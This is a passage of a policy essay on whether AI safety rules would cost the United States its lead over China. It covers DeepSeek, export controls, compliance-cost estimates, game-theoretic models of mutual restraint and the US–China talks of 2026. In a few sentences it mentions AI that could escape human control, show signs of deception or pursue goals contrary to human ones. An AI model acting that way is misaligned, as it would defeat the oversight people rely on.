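Piper's comparison therefore makes the public reaction weaker evidence for premise 2, but it does not refute the premise. Fourth place is still close to first, although the unreleased o3 suggests the real gap was somewhat larger than the rankings showed.

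### Amodei's case for export controls

Dario Amodei, chief executive of DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic, gave the most detailed estimate of the gap. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in late January 2025, he argued that V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older. He considered V3 the real innovation and R1 much less interesting, because R1 essentially repeated what OpenAI had done with o1.

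Amodei also argued that V3's cost was normal. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year, so matching American models from a year earlier should cost a quarter as much. He thought V3 was worse than those models by about a factor of two in training cost, so it should cost one-eighth as much. Eight times V3's $5.576 million is about $45 million, and he said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, so on these numbers V3 was on trend at best.

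The conclusion depends heavily on the fourfold rate, which Amodei called a guess. A 2020 paper by his team had suggested a rate of about 1.68-fold a year from better algorithms alone. At that rate, V3 should have cost a bit less than a third as much as Sonnet. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 cost less than a fifth as much and was well ahead of the trend. Amodei had reason to prefer the fourfold rate, because the 2020 estimate left out hardware and progress had probably sped up since then.

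Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to need millions of chips, which American companies would have. If China also had them, both countries would have such AI, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. Otherwise, the United States and its allies would have a temporary lead that AI-driven research might make permanent. He therefore wanted tighter export controls, since a country can smuggle $1 billion worth of chips but would struggle to hide $100 billion worth.

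Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) drew the opposite lesson, arguing that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to use chips more efficiently. Amodei replied that DeepSeek had not been much shorter of chips than American companies, so scarcity was not the main reason for its innovations. That reply relies on the unconfirmed report of 50,000 chips. DeepSeek's engineers did work hard to reduce communication between chips, which is slower on the H800 than on the H100. The controls probably encouraged some of DeepSeek's efficiency, but this doesn't mean they helped China overall, because a company with better chips could use the same techniques and train a larger model.

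Amodei accepted premise 1 and regarded China as a serious competitor, but his remedy was to slow China down. He did not argue for removing safety rules at home, though his essay did not argue for them either. The podcaster Nathan Labenz noted, in a comment quoted in *DeepSeek Don’t Panic*, that the essay uses the word "control" 24 times, always about exports, and never mentions safety or alignment. In 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown.

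### Goldstein and Salib's case for a truce

In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, doubted that China had caught up. They cited Amodei's estimate of the trend, OpenAI's lead with o3, and OpenAI's claim, made without published evidence, that DeepSeek had distilled one of OpenAI's models. But they mainly argued that if China had caught up, the United States should race less.

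They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should probably run if the opponent has all ten miles to go, but two runners who are both at the starting line should agree to cancel the race.

Let p be the probability that the United States wins, W how much better winning would be than the present situation, and C how much worse losing would be. Racing is better than a truce on average only if pW > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(W + C). If losing is twice as bad as winning is good, the United States needs more than a two-thirds chance of winning. If the two countries are evenly matched, each has only a one-half chance.

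The argument uses premise 2 against the race argument's conclusion. It also explains why a truce would be hard to get when one side is well ahead, because the leader would rather keep racing. But if nobody can call off the race, a close contest is a reason to race harder, as Goldstein and Salib acknowledge. So whether a close race favors a truce depends on whether each country could trust the other to stop, which is the subject of premise 4.

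Goldstein and Salib propose a joint AI laboratory with an American and a Chinese chief executive, equal control and an equal split of the profits. If it stayed ahead of every other developer, both countries would get the most powerful systems at the same time. Each country would only need to know that nobody was secretly building something better, which would be difficult to hide because the best systems require huge data centers. They cite the New START treaty between the United States and Russia as a precedent, although they concede that its inspections have broken down.

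Distrust is also strong among the people building the models. In September 2026 the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote that if he held up his company's training, other companies' models would advance anyway and end his career in the same way. He felt he had no choice but to join "the cruel arms race," and he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. The post went viral in China, and Zhang (2026) translated it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Many Americans make the same argument about countries rather than companies.

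### The gap in late 2026

The best open-weight models are now Chinese. They are some months behind the leading American models, but American companies use them widely. The Record reported in November 2026 that the Republican chairs of two House committees had named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples, and attributed the trend to low prices, easy customization and good performance. This adoption shows that Chinese models are good enough for a lot of commercial work. It is weak evidence about who will build the first superintelligence, because a company that wants a cheap model doesn't need the most powerful one.

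Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, may account for some of the closeness. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the web pages used to train V3-Base included many answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek denied adding them deliberately. According to an entry in Gwern's *‘DeepSeek’ directory*, Anthropic in 2026 accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using over 24,000 fake accounts to collect more than 16 million conversations with Anthropic's models. Distillation can keep a company close behind a rival, but the company needs other methods to get ahead.

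The gap in computing power is much larger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has as much computing power as 81,000 H100 chips and will reach the equivalent of 141,000 by early 2028. In a separate article that November, Epoch AI estimated that the site had about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center.

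If training becomes four times more efficient each year, as Amodei estimated, a developer with 7% of its rival's computing power could train an equal model a little less than two years later. Chinese companies are much closer than that because some use Western chips, leading American companies don't spend all their computing power on training one model, and published research and distillation save the followers a lot of work. Amodei expected rising training costs to quickly end the period in which several companies could build good reasoning models. He was right that the gap in computing power would grow, but so far it has not left Chinese models far behind.

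It could still do so, because China cannot soon make enough chips of its own. Epoch AI found that Nvidia's supply of the fast memory that AI chips need is 73 times Huawei's in 2026 and should be 11 times Huawei's by 2028. Meanwhile, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia roughly 200 times Huawei's total computing power in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. If AI systems begin to do most AI research, as Aschenbrenner predicted, the number of chips will limit how many artificial researchers each country can run, and a lead of a few months could grow quickly.

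Premise 2 is therefore true of the models companies have released, but much less true of the computing power they will need for later models. American policy affects both. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. A sale of that size could shrink the American lead even if the United States adopted no new safety rules.

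## Whether safety rules would cost the United States its lead

Worries about an AI race appeared in Piper's section of Vox two years before DeepSeek alarmed Washington. In February 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said "The race starts today" at a launch event for ChatGPT. In response, the Future Perfect newsletter ran *Are we racing toward AI catastrophe?* (2023), a column Piper probably wrote.

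The columnist worried about how competition affects people who would otherwise be careful, not about whether Microsoft took search customers from Google. Most researchers who saw signs of deception in their own system would stop and investigate. But a company in a winner-takes-all market prioritizes releasing its system before a competitor does, and every safety check gives the competitor time. Similarly, fear that China will get a powerful weapon first could push the United States to deploy systems that aren't ready.

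This reasoning accepts part of premise 3, because it assumes that safety checks take time that a rival can use. The columnist concluded that the race itself should be avoided, and cited OpenAI's charter as an example of a plan for doing so. The charter commits the company to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to AGI before it does. Few American officials would describe a Chinese project that way, so such a promise does little to prevent a race between countries.

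In July 2024 Piper (2024) interviewed Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, about the bill and its critics. She wrote that the bill would require companies training models that cost more than $100 million to test them for safety and be able to shut them off after an incident. In August the careers organization 80,000 Hours pointed out that no existing model was expensive enough for the bill to cover. The State Senate approved the bill 32 to 1 and the Assembly 48 to 16, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *In Support of SB 1047*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Zvi's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* summarizes most of the required safeguards as having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it.

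Neither the 2023 column nor Piper's review of Aschenbrenner estimates how long safety rules would delay the United States or discusses whether China would slow down in return.

### The cost of complying

In November 2025, Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, quantified premise 3 in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Alexander, 2025). He considered that year's main safety bills, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These bills required the largest companies to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results to the government. He estimated that these rules, together with the ones activists were likely to ask for next, would add 1% to 2% to the cost of training a model.

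In his reply, *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Rohit Krishnan quotes the two figures behind this estimate, about $25 million for testing and $25 billion for training. Testing would therefore cost 0.1% as much as training. People at AI companies told Alexander that most of the cost would be in complexity, staff and delay, and suggested multiplying by ten, which gives his lower figure of 1%. He allowed perhaps another 1% for future requirements such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

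So the published budgets support only a small part of the estimate, and the rest depends on the judgment of people Alexander does not name. Even the $25 million is a guess. He put METR's yearly budget at $5 million and that of Apollo Research, another nonprofit that tests models, at $15 million, then allowed for the higher salaries at companies.

The percentage also depends on the size of the model. A $25 million testing program would add 25% to the cost of a model at SB 1047's $100 million threshold. A small developer could probably use a cheaper program, but Alexander's figure applies only to the giant companies, which are also the ones that determine how far ahead the United States is.

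Alexander thought the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, and that this was worth one to two years. His numbers make it possible to turn a cost into a delay. If a company has a fixed budget and a rule raises its costs by a fraction c, the company can afford less training until its computing power has grown enough to make up the difference:

delay = T × log₁₀(1 + c)

Here T is the time that a tenfold difference in computing power is worth.

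| Added cost | Tenfold advantage becomes | Delay if T is one to two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.99-fold | 4 to 8 hours |
| 1% | 9.9-fold | 2 to 3 days |
| 2% | 9.8-fold | 3 to 6 days |
| 10% | 9.1-fold | 15 to 30 days |
| Ten rules at 10% each | 3.9-fold | 5 to 10 months |

The United States leads in released models by a matter of months. If the lead is four months, a 2% increase in costs would use up at most about a twentieth of it. Alexander accepted that a long series of rules, each ten times as expensive as he expected, could change the outcome of a close race.

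Alexander compared the effect of safety rules on the American lead with the effect of selling chips to China. Using projections from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, he wrote that allowing sales of advanced chips could cut the American advantage in computing power from at least tenfold to about twofold. By the same formula, that would shorten the lead by 8 to 17 months, about 80 times as much as the safety rules would. He noted that David Sacks, who cited the race in opposing safety regulation, had also worked to loosen the limits on chip sales.

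Some regulation could do more damage. Alexander's example was Colorado's 2024 AI law, which requires institutions that use AI to make decisions to assess it every year for algorithmic discrimination. That could slow adoption in schools, hospitals and small businesses, and he thought China hoped to win by adopting AI across its economy faster than the United States. But safety rules have a different aim, preventing severe harm, and few of them apply to ordinary users.

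### Krishnan's reply

Krishnan agreed with most of Alexander's points but thought the percentage measured the wrong thing. He argued that compliance slows the whole organization, because engineers have to wait for approvals and coordinate with more people. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but Krishnan thought it slowed the business by far more than that. He added that Facebook presumably considers the slowdown worthwhile because of the trouble the lawyers prevent.

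Alexander answered that he had already multiplied the direct cost by ten to cover this friction, so adding more would count it twice. Krishnan accepted 1% to 2% as an estimate of the extra cost, but he still regarded friction as a limit on speed, whereas Alexander treated it as an added cost.

The distinction matters because a slower pace shortens the lead further every year. If rules made American companies progress 10% more slowly while Chinese companies continued as before, the United States would lose 1.2 months of its lead each year, and a four-month lead would disappear in a little over three years. With a 2% slowdown, that would take more than 16 years. The loss would be smaller if Chinese companies copied American ones.

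Neither writer measured how much a safety law slows an AI company. Krishnan's Facebook example shows that friction can cost more than salaries, but he gives no figure for how much more, and a legal department deals with every law that affects a company, not only safety laws. He also observed that the major AI companies already spend enormous sums on testing and monitoring their models. A law that requires what a company already does should add little friction, apart from paperwork and the fear of being sued. Krishnan himself wrote that most proposals at the time did not yet seem to threaten American leadership.

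His stronger objection concerns later laws. He wrote that regulation tends to expand, citing finance after 2008 and aviation after the September 11 attacks. Alexander drew the opposite conclusion from aviation, arguing that because governments overreact after disasters, a cheap rule that prevents an AI disaster might also prevent much harsher rules.

Alexander thought safety rules might even help the United States stay ahead, because SB 53 requires companies to report how they protect unreleased models from theft. Krishnan replied that companies already guard models worth billions of dollars, and that Chinese progress did not seem to depend on stealing them. Better security would still help if Chinese spies tried to steal a much more powerful model, but it would have done little to preserve the lead so far.

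Premise 3 is therefore weak when applied to the testing and reporting laws that American legislatures have debated, but more plausible for rules that make companies wait.

### When two countries can both hold back

Even an expensive rule would leave the American lead intact if China accepted a similar one. Premise 4 rules out China's acceptance, and a simple game shows why people believe that premise. Each country either restrains its AI development or races. The first number in each pair is the value of the outcome to the United States, and the second is its value to China.

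| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back too. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and the same is true for China, so both race and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Sheehan described to Thompson.

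Suppose the countries agree to show restraint, and each has a probability q of catching the other cheating early enough to start racing too. A cheater gets 1 if caught and 4 if not, which averages 4 − 3q. Keeping the agreement gives 3, so even imperfect inspection makes cheating not worthwhile, as long as q is at least one-third.

Detection has to be more reliable if winning is worth more. If racing alone is worth 10 and q is the chance of catching a cheater, the cheater's average payoff is 10 − 9q, and q must be at least seven-ninths, or about 78%, to deter cheating. A more decisive lead therefore makes an agreement harder to keep, so premise 1 supports premise 4.

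The danger of losing control of AI instead makes racing less attractive. If a country that races alone will probably lose control of what it builds, its payoff might be only 2. Neither country then gains by cheating, even without inspectors. But each will hold back only if it expects the other to, because a country that holds back while the other races gets 0. Two governments that both fear superintelligence can therefore keep racing only because neither trusts the other.

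American policy can change some of these numbers. A safety rule requiring location-reporting chips, which Alexander listed as a likely future demand, would raise q in the example by helping inspectors monitor a pause. It would also protect the American lead by making chips harder to smuggle.

### What China wants

Beijing emphasizes industrial uses of AI, but Sheehan told Thompson that AI is by far the technology China's leaders care about most. American observers fit each new result into a story about how close AGI is, but he thought China's political leadership judged the evidence without assuming that AGI was close. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) similarly describes Chinese developers as competing along other lines of progress because of Beijing's priorities and limits on their industry.

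According to Chorzempa, Moonshot names AGI as a goal, and other Chinese companies talk to investors about recursive self-improvement. He also said that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and expect to benefit from American work on alignment and security.

Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab found that Chinese scientists tend to expect AGI to come gradually, through robots that learn from the physical world. Americans more often imagine a sudden explosion of intelligence in software. Qian suspected that these views reflect each country's resources, since China has a strong robotics industry but too few chips. A country that expects gradual progress has less reason to panic about a rival's short lead, but also less reason to accept limits on software.

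Krishnan warned that the Chinese Communist Party is very good at redirecting money once it sees a strategic opportunity, so its doubts about AGI might not last. Signs of a change came a year later, on November 16, 2026, when the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an intelligence explosion could produce AI with goals contrary to human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The *Qiushi* article did not call for slowing down, and it may reflect only the journal's own view.

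Two months earlier, Beijing had dismissed American warnings about AI destroying humanity as "fearmongering." The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column, described the Chinese government as more worried about people using AI to tear society apart.

### The talks of autumn 2026

Trump and Xi met in Washington in September and agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a meeting by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

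The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent announced that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump said the two would "do some joint guardrails." China's account of the meeting is short and adds little, according to jacquesthibs. Udinmwen wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the pledge will work.

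These agreements are evidence that China is willing to discuss AI risk. They don't refute premise 4, because none of them limits AI development. The military pledge would also be hard to verify, since an inspector would have to know who approved a strike and how much of the decision the software had already made. An agreement to run an incident channel is easier to keep, because answering a call doesn't slow either country's progress.

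### The danger of an authoritarian lead

People who use the race argument are often most worried about what China would do with a lead. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, warned that China could strengthen its weapons and launch cyberattacks on American industry. Bessent said, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." Elgan (2026) quotes both in *Let's compete with China on AI social impact* and disagrees, partly because AI advances spread between countries wherever they begin.

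The fear of dictators getting superintelligence deserves more weight than the slogans about it suggest. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. AI that did their work would remove that limit. A government with a large enough military advantage could then impose the same system abroad, and no later election could undo this. Alexander shares this fear and wrote that people who take superintelligence seriously are naturally reluctant to let dictators have it.

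The race argument is strongest if AI is about to start improving itself, China is only weeks or months behind, the proposed rule would slow American companies by about that much, and nobody could verify a Chinese promise to wait. Even a sensible rule could then give an authoritarian government the lead. Krishnan reached a similar conclusion by working through possible futures. Safety rules are disastrous in his scenario where every month matters and the rules significantly slow the United States, but they do little harm where the overhead is small.

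Piper has argued that progress fast enough to make a small lead decisive would also endanger the leading country. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that some Americans want. A government that expected to lose permanently might take great risks to prevent it. The danger of a Chinese lead is a good reason to protect models from theft and limit chip sales, but it supports dropping a safety rule only if the rule would slow the United States enough to change who leads.

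### Pacing without a pause

In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei warned that increasingly autonomous AI could escape human control and that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed his call for a slowdown. The two fears are compatible, because a technology can be dangerous in anyone's hands and more dangerous in some than in others, but Bauschard saw a contradiction in holding both.

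In his November sequel, Amodei opposed a general pause and proposed a law for the leading companies. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Trump's position also shifted, though by less. In September he told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins." In early November, Reuters reported, he said "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Taken literally, that condition allows more guardrails than the race argument does, because a country can lose a small lead without falling far behind. But on November 19, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation," which seems to rule out most of Amodei's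 law.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. One company's delay does little to stop its competitors, and Anthropic was continuing smaller-scale research in the meantime.

A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days would keep every leading American company from using its strongest new models for AI research, where they might speed up progress most. If the wait delayed American progress by its full length, it would use up half to three-quarters of a four-month lead, and a second wait could use up the rest. Premise 3 is a serious objection to that part of Amodei's plan, unless China also waits or tighter export controls lengthen the lead.
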